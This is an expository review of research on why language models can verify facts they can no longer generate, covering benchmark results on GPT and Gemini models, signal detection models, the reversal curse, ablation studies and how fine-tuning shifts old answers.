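Controlled fine-tuning shows the order clearly, but companies' models learn most of their facts in pretraining, from text that outsiders cannot count. Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two commercial model families, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3. They chose three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024 that they expected to differ in how much people write about them.

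| Record | Expected coverage | Sample per year | How they made a false version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing value of the S&P 500 share index | High | 100 days | Changed the value by up to 2% |
| Score of an NBA basketball game | Medium | 50 games | Changed the points by 1 to 10 |
| Mega Millions lottery numbers | Low | 40 draws | Changed two of the five main numbers by up to 20 |

The results varied with how much the training data was expected to cover each topic. On share prices, both model families exceeded 90% accuracy, which is consistent with ample exposure during training. On lottery numbers, none of the Gemini models could produce more than a few results from before 2010. Basketball fell in between, and for games from some years, the models could verify many scores that they could not produce.

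Errors on false statements follow the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 both accepted the same false share price in 3.0% of cases, the same false basketball score in 17.2% and the same false set of lottery numbers in 40.2%. The last figure suggests that many of the models' correct verdicts on real lottery numbers come from a tendency to answer yes.

Shared errors also support the idea that coverage matters. On true share prices, the two models were wrong together 2.26 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. We would expect this if some facts are rare in every model's training data. For false prices the ratio was 3.32, but that could also be because a false price that differs from the true one by a fraction of a percent is hard for any model to detect.

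The three records differ in difficulty as well as coverage. A lottery question requires five numbers and a "mega ball", while a share price is one number that a model can partly infer from the general level of the market at the time. Older and newer records of the same kind make a better comparison, and there too the models did better on more recent years. If the older facts appeared early in training, what the model learned afterwards may have interfered with them, as in the forgetting experiment, adding to the effect of low exposure. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it without access to the training data.

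Refusals also complicate the generation scores, because a refusal counts as a failure to generate. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two smaller OpenAI models, GPT 5.4 Mini and Nano, often declined to give lottery numbers. No model refused a verification question, so when a company discourages its model from guessing, the gap between the two scores widens even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

### Settling a dispute about a basketball score

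Davidson and colleagues show what the gap means in practice with an example in which Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. On games from this period, GPT 5.4 produces the right score half the time. It accepts a true score with probability 0.80 and rejects a false one with probability 0.88.

If Alice and Bob ask the model for the score, they have an even chance of getting the right one. If they show it each proposed score separately, it accepts Alice's, which is correct, and rejects Bob's in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of cases. It accepts only Bob's in 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%, of cases. In the remaining cases it accepts both scores or neither, which doesn't settle who is right.

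The multiplication assumes that the model's two verdicts on a game are independent. They probably aren't, since a model that has retained the score will tend to get both right. Given only the two acceptance rates, the share of disputes in which only Alice's score passes could be between 68% and 80%. The table compares independence with one simple alternative, in which the model gets both verdicts right on half the games and gives independent verdicts on the rest.

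| The model accepts | If all verdicts are independent | If it knows half the games |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true score | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Only the false score | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Neither | 17.6% | 15.2% |

Alice's chances hardly change, but Bob's double. To find the real values, one would have to count the pairs of verdicts game by game.

Alice and Bob could also show the model both scores at once and ask which is right. Acceptance rates of 80% and 12% correspond to a d′ of about 2.0, so by the earlier conversion to AUC, the model would choose the true score about 92% of the time.

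This example is better evidence of a real gap than the models' overall averages. A model that knew half the scores and guessed at random on the rest would have a balanced accuracy of 75%, while GPT 5.4 reached 84%. By the measure in the table's last column, GPT 5.4 would be right 68% of the time even about games whose score it could not produce. With only 50 games per year in the sample, this advantage is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

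If Alice and Bob consult different models, their dispute may become harder to settle. Gemini 3 Flash was better overall than GPT 5.4 on all three kinds of record. When exactly one of the two models generated the right answer, it was GPT 5.4 about 15% of the time, compared with about 32% when exactly one judged a true statement correctly. A model that is clearly better at producing facts may thus have a smaller advantage in checking them.

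### Smaller models and more reasoning

Companies often make small models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap between verification and generation was wider in the smaller, distilled models of both model families, and concluded that distillation widens it.

Much of the widening gap between the two scores follows from how the tests are scored. The earlier calculation for GPT 5.4 assumed that a model only guesses when verifying facts it cannot produce. Under that assumption, the gap grows as the generation score falls. The table extends the calculation to all six models, with scores averaged over share prices, basketball and lottery numbers.

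| Model | Generation | Verification | Verification predicted from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

For five of the six models, the prediction is within 0.02 of the actual score. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap, 0.39, but its verification score is below chance, so the gap cannot mean that it recognizes facts it fails to produce. These averages therefore give no good reason to think that distillation preserves recognition better than recall. They also combine records that the models know well with records they barely know, which can hide a real gap on the records in between.

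The small models seldom produced a correct answer that the largest model in their family had missed. The share of such answers was 7.1% for GPT 5.4 Mini, 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and less than 1% for the smallest model in each family. The facts that a small model can produce are therefore nearly a subset of those that the large one can produce. The smaller Gemini models were also more inclined to accept statements as true. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 82% of true statements and rejected 83% of false ones, while Flash Lite accepted 78% and rejected only 56%. Distillation may not be the cause, because Flash Lite also differs from Pro in size and in the precision of its stored weights.

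More reasoning did not help the models recall facts. When Davidson and colleagues raised the effort setting from low to medium, no generation score changed by more than 0.01. Verification changed mainly in its balance of errors, and in opposite directions in the two families. GPT 5.4 went from accepting 82% of true statements to 90%, and from rejecting 64% of false ones to 61%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite became more skeptical, going from accepting 78% of true statements to 63%, and from rejecting 56% of false ones to 63%. Its overall score fell by four points. Because the gap between generation and verification changes with the effort setting, it cannot be a direct measure of what the weights contain.

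### A study that found no gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a different result on factual questions. They asked when a model can improve by checking its own answers, and they expected this to work poorly for facts. They reasoned that a model can answer a trivia question only if it has learned the relevant fact, and that checking the answer will not supply a fact it hasn't learned.

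Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Each model gave 128 answers per question and then rated each one as correct or incorrect. The researchers kept the answers with the better ratings and measured how this changed accuracy. Before filtering, the models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 13.87%, 29.09% and 41.45% correctly. Filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point at any size, and in some cases it lowered accuracy slightly.

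Davidson and colleagues reply that the facts in such a benchmark are widely covered, so the models had already seen them often enough for the two abilities to converge. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even the largest model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and so could not yet both produce and verify the other answers. The reply works only if the model could also verify few of those other answers. Neither study shows that this was the case.

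The two studies also define the generation-verification gap differently. Davidson and colleagues use the term for the difference between two test scores, while Song and colleagues use it for the accuracy gained by filtering the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and, when checking its answers, accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, 0.285 out of 0.705, or about 40%, are right, a gain of about ten percentage points. But if the model never writes the right answer, the gain is zero, however reliably it would recognize that answer if someone else proposed it. Song and colleagues' measure therefore can't show that a model still recognizes "Hoibalbali" after losing the ability to write it.

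The result does count against a broader claim, because the models' checks added almost nothing for facts that were partly accessible. There must have been many such facts, with both right and wrong answers among the 128 attempts. The checking method may be partly responsible. On math problems, the same quick rating was less stable than a check with written reasoning, and *Verification Mirage* found that models are especially lenient towards their own mistakes. A direct test would be to take the questions that a model failed in all 128 attempts, show it the reference answer and a plausible false answer on separate occasions, and count how often it accepts each.

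## Why one memory can pass one test and fail the other

A fine-tuned model's ability to verify a fact appears earlier and lasts longer than its ability to generate it. A single memory would produce this pattern if generation required more of it than verification did. Another explanation is that the weights hold two memories of the fact, a durable one for recognizing the answer and a fragile one for producing it.

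### One strength and two decisions

Suppose that, as in signal detection theory, each possible answer to a question has some evidence behind it. The evidence for wrong answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence for the right answer follows one with mean d′ and the same standard deviation. Here d′ represents the strength of the memory, which increases with training on the fact and decreases with forgetting.

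To generate an answer, the model picks the one with the most evidence, so the right answer has to beat every rival. With m possible answers, the probability of this is

P(generate) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx.

Here x is the evidence for the right answer, and φ(x − d′) is its probability density. Φ(x) is the chance that one wrong answer has less evidence than x, and Φ(x) raised to the power m − 1 is the chance that all m − 1 wrong answers do. The integral averages this chance over all values of x.

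To verify an answer, the model only compares one candidate with a threshold. An unbiased judge puts the threshold halfway between the two curves, at d′/2, and is then right with probability

P(correct yes/no) = Φ(d′/2).

This formula does not include the number of possible answers. The table compares the two and adds a choice among four options, which uses the generation formula with m = 4.

| Memory strength (d′) | Generation, 1,000 possible answers | Generation, 100,000 possible answers | Choice among four options | Yes/no verification |
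|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 72% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 76% | 36% | 99% | 98% |
| 3 | 41% | 9% | 96% | 93% |
| 2 | 12% | 1% | 82% | 84% |
| 1 | 2% | under 0.1% | 55% | 69% |

As d′ falls from 4 to 2, generation among 1,000 answers drops by 64 points and verification by 14. One memory can therefore produce both a steep drop in generation and a slow decline in verification. In generation, the right answer has to exceed the strongest of 999 wrong answers, which typically has evidence of about 3.2. In verification, a single wrong answer chosen at random usually has evidence near zero.

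Evidence that is too weak to rank the right answer above all 999 wrong answers can still rank it above a typical wrong one. At a strength of 2, the model produces the right answer only 12% of the time but scores 84% on yes/no questions. Guessing doesn't explain this gap in the table, because if the model got those 12% right and guessed at random on the rest, it would score only 56% on the yes/no questions.

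These percentages are illustrative and do not carry over to real models, because the normal curves, the independence of the rivals and the figure of 1,000 are assumptions that were not fitted to data. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4's yes/no answers corresponded to a d′ of about 2. The table gives 12% generation at that d′, but GPT 5.4 produced half the scores correctly. This could be because it knows some games very well and others hardly at all, in which case its averages would match no single row of the table. The foils were also close to the true scores, which makes d′ smaller than it would be against random rivals.

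The distinction between the two decisions is older than language models. Davidson and colleagues trace it to research on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. In link prediction, a true link only has to score higher than false ones, while in triplet classification it has to score above a fixed threshold, which requires calibration.

Verification can fail in a way that generation cannot. Suppose later training lowered the evidence for every answer by the same amount. The right answer would still rank first, so generation would not suffer, but a model that kept its old threshold for accepting an answer would start rejecting right answers.

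### Answers of several tokens

In the formula, the model picks a whole answer at once, but a real model has to get every token right. If it gives each of a name's four tokens a probability of 0.8, sampling will produce the full name only 41% of the time. If later training lowers each probability to 0.5, the figure falls to 6%. A verdict of "True" or "False" needs only one correct choice. Davidson and colleagues think this difference probably widens the gap between the two tests in language models.

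The multiplication applies to sampling. Greedy decoding always picks a token with a probability of 0.8, so the model writes the name every time. But the answer will be wrong if another token becomes more probable than the correct one at even one of the four steps.

The steps also differ in difficulty, because each token the model writes is a cue for the next. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. A model could give a person's full birth date, such as October 2, 1996, but fail to give the birth year alone. The training text always put the month and day before the year, so the model needed to write them first.

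The first token of an invented name such as Hoibalbali is probably the hardest to produce, because the question is its only cue. A model that has stopped producing the name might still complete it if a researcher supplied the first syllable.

### The candidate as a cue

A verification question supplies the whole name of the cure, and each token in the prompt affects how a language model processes the tokens after it. A model may no longer be able to recall the cure when given the disease, but still be able to recall the disease when it reads the cure's name. It can then compare that disease with the one in the question. In the simple account, supplying the name makes no difference, because the evidence for Hoibalbali is the same whether the model has to produce the name or reads it in the prompt.

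Verification might be easier than generation because it involves fewer competing responses and offers a better cue. If only the number of possible responses mattered, any yes/no question about a fact would be easier than stating the fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could give nearly everyone's birth date but had trouble saying whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After practicing that question on 2,500 people, a model was right 60.4% of the time about people it had not practiced on, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose to 75.9% after practice on 10,000 people and 95.3% after 50,000. When the model had learned to write the month before answering, 10,000 people were enough to reach 94.2%.

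The difference was larger on a harder task, in which the models had to say which of five arbitrary groups a person's field of study belonged to. After training on examples about 50,000 people, a model scored 99.3% when it wrote the field first and 31.6% when it didn't. Chance is 20%.

To answer "Was Anya born in an even month?", the model has to retrieve "October" internally and then classify it, because the month is not in the prompt. This makes it different from a verification question, which supplies the answer to check. The comparison suggests that much of the advantage of verification comes from having the candidate answer in the prompt, and that limiting the model to a small set of responses is not enough to produce that advantage.

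The main experiments used small models, but Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same weakness in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It could state the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 almost perfectly, but it was right 52.3% of the time when asked to compare them. They still found such failures in GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024. Models that write out their reasoning can avoid the problem by stating the fact first.

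### What would count against a single strength

If one strength determines both scores, anything that changes it must move them in the same direction. A graph of verification against generation, with one point for each stage of training, should show a single rising curve. The account would be wrong if some treatment raised one score and lowered the other, if two treatments left generation equal but verification different, or if a model could reliably generate some facts that it could not verify.

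Verification has to mean sensitivity here, since caution alone can lower the share of true candidates a model accepts.

The training experiments pass an easy version of this test, since the two scores rise and fall in the order they would if the model moved along one curve and then back. A stricter version would compare verification at two points with the same generation score, one while that score is rising and one while it is falling. If verification were higher at the second point, the first round of training must have had a lasting effect that a single strength does not describe.

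After generation had collapsed, verification settled at a higher level in models that had trained longer on the facts. A single memory strength behind both tests could explain this, because models can differ in strength even when their generation scores are all near zero. With 100,000 possible answers, strengths of 1 and 2 both leave generation at 1% or less, but verification is 69% at strength 1 and 84% at strength 2.

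### The reversal curse

Stronger evidence comes from changing the order in which the training sentences present a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama 1 models on sentences about fictitious celebrities. Some sentences put the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and others put the description first. Each group had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways.

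The largest GPT-3 model named the right person from a description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had started with the description, but never when they had started with the name. The models also couldn't give the description from the name if training had put the description first. Changing the model size, training on more facts and adding extra examples in both orders didn't help.

Much of this happens because models are trained only to predict what comes next. A sentence that starts with "Daphne Barrington" trains a model to get from her name to the film, but not from the film to her name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks with text on both sides, was less prone to the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reduced it by training models on each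 text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

Berglund and colleagues tested only generation and the probability of the correct name. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, added multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same fictitious celebrities and asked each question with and without four answer options. All the options came from facts in the same group, so a model could not pick the right one just because it was familiar. The table gives the range of scores across the six models.

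| Training sentences start with | Question gives | Open question | Four options (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name | Description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description | Name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description | Description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The open scores measure how many words of the correct answer appear in the response, so a few points can come from partial matches.

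In the second row, the models almost never produce the name but often recognize it. Taken alone, this result is consistent with a single weak memory. Scores of 65% to 78% on four-option questions correspond to a memory strength (d′) of about 1.3 to 1.8. At that strength, a model choosing among 100,000 possible answers would produce the right name less than 1% of the time.

The probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured fit less well. Given the description, their GPT-3 models assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. That suggests the association from description to name has a strength of about zero, which would give 25% accuracy with four options. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the extra evidence comes from the options. Once the name is in the prompt, the model can follow the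 association in the direction it learned, from name to description.

### Facts that models generate but cannot recognize

The last row of the table contradicts the simple account. Given a description, the models name the right person about 90% of the time. When the same question comes with four names, including the right one, they do no better than chance. On the simple account, a memory strong enough for a model to produce the right name over every other name should also be strong enough for it to choose that name over three alternatives.

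To find the reason, Lin and colleagues told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. One training sentence stated that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Given this description and four names, a Llama 2 model wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. It had started from one of the names and attached the description to it.

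When training had presented facts description first, the models recalled them with a name as the subject in 70.5% to 89.0% of these multiple-choice questions. Before fine-tuning, the models showed the same preference for starting from names when asked about real celebrities. Starting from a name fails for description-first facts because the model never learned to get from the name to the description. The options prompt it to use that missing association instead of the one it learned, from description to name. Lin and colleagues tried several changes to training, but none did much to remove the preference.

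The strength of a fact in the model's memory therefore depends on the cue, and a candidate answer can be a worse cue than the question alone. When the cues are equally good, generation still usually fails first because of the competition between answers.

The same holds for people, who sometimes fail to recognize words that they can recall. Many do not recognize "Cooper" as a famous author's name but can easily give the surname of the author whose first names are James Fenimore. Tulving and Wiseman found only a moderate relationship between recognizing a word and recalling it, which would be hard to explain if both depended on a single memory strength.

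For the invented diseases, the order of disease and cure within the training sentences may also matter. Both example sentences about Hoibalbali name the disease first. If all ten paraphrases did so, the model had little practice recalling the disease from the cure, and the candidate would be a weaker cue than it was for Lin and colleagues' name-first facts. A researcher could measure how much the cue contributes by training half the facts in each order and running both tests during later training.

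### Reversed questions in newer models

The reversal curse is milder for facts that models learn from the web, where many sentences state a fact in each order. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given those parents' names, could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

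In 2026, Calderon and colleagues found a smaller difference. They compared direct questions, which follow the order of a Wikipedia passage, with reversed ones, counting only facts that a model had encoded. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones. With reasoning, the difference shrank from about nine points to two. Twelve of the 13 models had more trouble generating answers to reversed questions.

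When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that only recall fails. Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests a more cautious reading, because a model that sees the options in the prompt can start from each one and follow the association forwards. It can then answer a reversed question without having learned the backward association, so a correct answer does not show that it has learned it.

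### Other studies in which checking seems worse

Most of the well-known studies in which models seem poor at checking what they can produce involve something other than memory for a fact.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* that, in September 2023, ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8 but responded "False" to the statement that 7 + 8 = 15. To measure such contradictions on trivia questions, they told a model to write one correct and one misleading answer, then asked it which was correct. They counted the model as consistent if it chose the answer it had offered as correct, whether or not that answer was true.

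In tests from June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. It was consistent 95.3% of the time on trivia, but 62.0% on an arithmetic puzzle that required changing one number to reach a given total. Weak memories would probably produce a few contradictions on trivia, because small differences between prompts can change which answer the model gives.

Li and colleagues also reduced the inconsistency by fine-tuning Alpaca-30B, an open model, on its own consistent pairs of responses, without labels showing which answers were true. Its average consistency rose from 60% to 93%. This suggests that many of the contradictions came from how the model handled the two kinds of prompt rather than from missing information.

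West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarization and common-sense questions. On ten of them, at least one of the models beat people at generating responses but did worse than people at selecting the right response from a list. These results compare models with people, so they do not show that a model's own generation score exceeds its selection score.

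The tasks also differ from factual recall in that many of the competing answers are correct instead of one, and a model succeeds if it writes any good summary. Choosing a summary can be much harder if the wrong options are subtle. GPT-4 scored 100% when the wrong options were on unrelated topics and 19% when they were carefully chosen. Davidson and colleagues regard this gap between writing and choosing summaries as a different kind from the one for facts, and it need not have the same cause.

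*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating one. Stronger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, did slightly better at choosing on nearly all the tasks. If both tasks rely on the same memory, choosing should bring little or no benefit. Suppose the memory's strength is 3, the threshold for accepting an answer is 1.5, and there are 1,000 possible answers. The model will reject 93% of random foils. But it generates a wrong answer only when the evidence for that answer is unusually high, typically above 3. This is well above the threshold, so the model will accept its own mistake if the evidence is the same when it checks.

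Checking an answer can help only if the model has different evidence when it checks than when it generates, for instance because the candidate answer acts as a new cue. This may explain why Song and colleagues gained almost nothing by filtering a model's own answers to trivia questions. The same memory could produce both their result and a large gap between generation and verification scores when a researcher supplies the wrong answers.

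### Whether verification uses different parts of the network

Psychologists have proposed that recognition in people relies on two processes, a quick sense of familiarity and the recollection of details. Researchers can look for separate processes in a language model by switching off parts of the network. If one part served only verification and another only recall, disabling either part should damage the ability it serves and spare the other.

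Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this from five open models in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They mainly studied how models judge texts, for example whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. They traced which components affected the judgment when the model gave a rating from 1 to 5, and which affected it when the model chose a label such as "Yes" or "No". They call the shared components the "latent evaluator".

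They then set the output of these components to zero and tested the models on two kinds of factual task. In the recall test, the model completed statements such as "The capital of X is", with no candidate answers in the prompt. In the verification test, it judged true and false claims from the CREAK dataset. For comparison, they repeated both tests with the same number of randomly chosen components disabled. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures for random components are averages of three trials.

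| Model | Recall: intact | Recall: no evaluator | Recall: random removal | Claims: intact | Claims: no evaluator | Claims: random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.3 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 87.0 | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.3 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.3 | 46.3 | 62.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.7 | 5.7 | 11.5 | 78.5 | 47.5 | 48.7 |

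In both Gemma models, disabling the evaluator lowered recall by 11 to 13 points and barely affected claim verification. This could mean that some components serve recall alone, but almost the same result would occur if both tests relied on one memory. In the simple account with 1,000 possible answers, when generation falls from 60% to 50%, verification falls by only about one point.

The smaller Qwen model's results are harder to explain. Removing the evaluator and random removal both reduced its recall to less than 5%, but it judged 84.0% of claims correctly after losing the evaluator and only 48.0% after random removal. If a single memory strength determined both scores, similar recall should come with similar verification. But the random removals may have broken the model's ability to give any sensible verdict, whatever it remembered. The recall and verification tests also covered different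 facts, so their scores may not reflect the same memories.

The results for Gemma-3-12B are also a reason not to treat multiple-choice and yes/no questions as the same test. Its evaluator includes three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens. Disabling only these three lowered the model's scores on multiple-choice exams in clinical knowledge, algebra and physics by 14 to 18 points. Recall fell only from 60.3% to 60.0%, and claim verification from 80.5% to 78.0%.

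Feldhus and colleagues also traced the components that the models used to judge the claims. In their main analyses, these components included 78% to 92% of the evaluator in Gemma-3-12B and 49% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 5% by chance. Yet both models could still judge claims well with the evaluator disabled. A component can take part in a task without being necessary for it, because other components may be able to do the same work.

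The evidence for separate circuits is therefore mixed and varies between model families. A direct experiment would use fine-tuned facts that a model can both generate and verify. Researchers could disable a set of components and then run both tests on each fact, with swapped foils and a control question to check that the model can still answer yes or no.

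## What later training changes inside the network

At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. The last layer, the readout, uses the final hidden state to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability. Later training can spoil an old answer by damaging what is specific to that fact, or by moving the hidden states of all old facts together so that other answers outscore the right ones.

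Palit, Draye and colleagues separate these two kinds of change in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They started with a network simple enough to analyze with equations, then trained a small Transformer (the design most language models use) from scratch, and finally fine-tuned a pretrained language model.

### How new facts move all the old ones

In the simplest network, a fact pairs a key, which stands for the subject and the question, with a value, which is the answer. Every key has the form

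k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e.

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, and e is a random direction specific to one fact. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a real model, keys resemble one another partly because questions about different facts share wording, such as "What is the cure for..." in questions about different diseases.

A layer of weights, W, turns the key into a hidden state, h = Wk. When the network trains on a new fact b, it changes W so that the hidden state of b moves against δ_b, the gradient of the loss with respect to that state. The same change in W also moves the hidden state of every old fact a, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys, k_b · k_a. Over all the new facts, the old state moves at the rate

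ḣ_a = −average of (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average of the gradients δ_b. The approximation works because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The specific parts of two keys hardly overlap, which leaves only the shared part, α. Nothing in −α δ̄ depends on the old fact, so all old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed. This is the common shift.

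The shift is large only if the updates from the new facts point in similar directions. Suppose the old answers come from the whole vocabulary and the new answers all come from one part of it. At first, the model spreads probability over the whole vocabulary when asked about the new subjects, so training on each new fact moves probability towards the same part, and these updates add up. The updates that favour the right answer within that part differ from fact to fact and mostly cancel.

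The common shift also develops quickly. With n new facts, each fact's gradient affects its own hidden state with weight 1/n, while the average gradient affects every state with weight α. In the simulations, n was 128 and α was 0.5, so the average gradient had 64 times the weight. A model can therefore stop producing its old answers before it has learned many of the new ones.

### Why the old answers keep their order

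The readout is linear, so if all old hidden states move by the same amount, the logits of all old facts also change by the same amount. Suppose a question about an old fact gives the right answer a logit of 8, a wrong old answer 5, and an answer from the later training 4. The table compares the effect of a common shift that adds 6 to the logits of new answers with the effect of later training that instead lowers the logit of this one right answer by 4. The percentages assume there are no other answers.

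| | Right old answer | Wrong old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 8 (93.6%) | 5 (4.7%) | 4 (1.7%) |
| After a common shift | 8 (11.8%) | 5 (0.6%) | 10 (87.6%) |
| After damage to this fact alone | 4 (21.2%) | 5 (57.6%) | 4 (21.2%) |

After the common shift, the model gives the new answer, so it fails the generation test. But the right answer still scores 3 higher than the wrong old one, which makes it about 20 times as probable, just as before. Subtracting 6 from the scores of all new answers would make the model give the right answer again. In the last row, the right answer scores lower than another old answer, and no correction that applies equally to all facts can fix that.

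### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues looked for this pattern in an eight-layer Transformer they had trained on biographies of 4,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each kind of fact, the researchers split the possible answers at random into two halves. Half the people had answers from the first half, and the rest had answers from the second. Once the model could recall every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people. They counted an old fact as recalled if the model ranked the first token of the answer above all other tokens.

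When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of all the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from the second half, the model still recalled most old facts with answers in that half, but recall of the others went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** Recall fell to 12%, at a point when the model had learned only about 38% of the new facts.
- **Recovery.** Recall partly returned as the model learned the rest, although none of the old facts appeared in the training data.
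- **Erosion.** Recall then declined slowly and did not come back.

At the lowest point of the collapse, the right answer still ranked above all other answers from the old half for 86% of the old facts. Any errors on these facts came from the model ranking new answers above the right one.

Recovery depends on normalization, a step in every Transformer that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a growing common shift shrinks the part of the state that is specific to the fact. If the two parts are perpendicular, normalization reduces the specific part to 71% of the full length when the shift is equally long, and to 32% when the shift is three times as long.

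At first, this shrinking lowers the loss on the new facts. The model has never seen the new people, so the specific part of their hidden states points confidently to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the specific part points to the right answers, and shrinking it does harm. Training then reduces the shift. In the equations, the shift grows when

σ γ_shared − s γ_specific

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Here s is the length of the shift and σ the length of the specific part. Each γ is a margin, which measures how strongly one part of the hidden state favors the right new answer over the model's current prediction. The shared margin soon falls close to zero, because the shift can steer the model to the second half of the answers but cannot pick one of them. The specific margin starts out negative, so the shift grows, and turns positive as the model learns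 the new facts, so the shift shrinks. When the researchers removed normalization from the simple network, the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

As the shift shrinks, the old answers return because their readout weights have barely changed. In the simple network, these weights changed by about 10% over all of the later training, compared with more than 60% for the answers in the new half.

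The recovery is incomplete because the force that reduces the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, and because the readout keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Each new fact also gives each old hidden state a small push. Nothing reverses these pushes, so they accumulate and cause the erosion. They move an old fact towards the answers of the new facts that most resemble it. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as that of a random new fact.

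The timing of the recovery supports this explanation. When the researchers varied the learning rate and batch size, the lowest point of the Transformer's collapse moved from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. The end of the collapse therefore tracked the share of new facts learned rather than the number of training steps.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term "spurious forgetting" for drops in performance that reflect a change in how a model approaches a task rather than a loss of knowledge. The common shift may be one cause of such drops, and a change in the form of the model's answers can be another.

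### Removing the shift

To test whether the shift causes the collapse, Palit and colleagues removed the shift. At each stage of the later training, they averaged the change in the logits over all affected old facts of the same kind, such as birthplaces. They then subtracted this average from each fact's logits and scored the answers again. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow erosion. The average is the same for every person, so it could not have supplied any particular person's birthplace.

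They also did the reverse, adding only the average change to the original logits. This alone produced a collapse and a recovery, though the collapse was shallower than in the trained model. For many old facts, the common shift brings the correct answer close to being outscored by another, and the changes specific to each fact then cause it to be outscored. The first Transformer lacked the feedforward layers found in ordinary language models, so the researchers repeated the test with a version that had them. In that version, subtracting the average change raised recall at the lowest point of the collapse from 53% to 99%.

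Practicing a few old facts also counters the shift. In the simple network, mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the later training raised the lowest recall of the remaining old facts from 17% to 50%. Their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%, because practicing one fact does little to prevent the erosion of another.

The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model with about a billion weights. It recalled 87% of 422 old facts, such as the headquarters of companies. They fine-tuned it on one of two sets of new facts. One set randomly assigned real employers, birth cities, nationalities and languages to invented people, and the other named the manufacturers of real but little-known products. No new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

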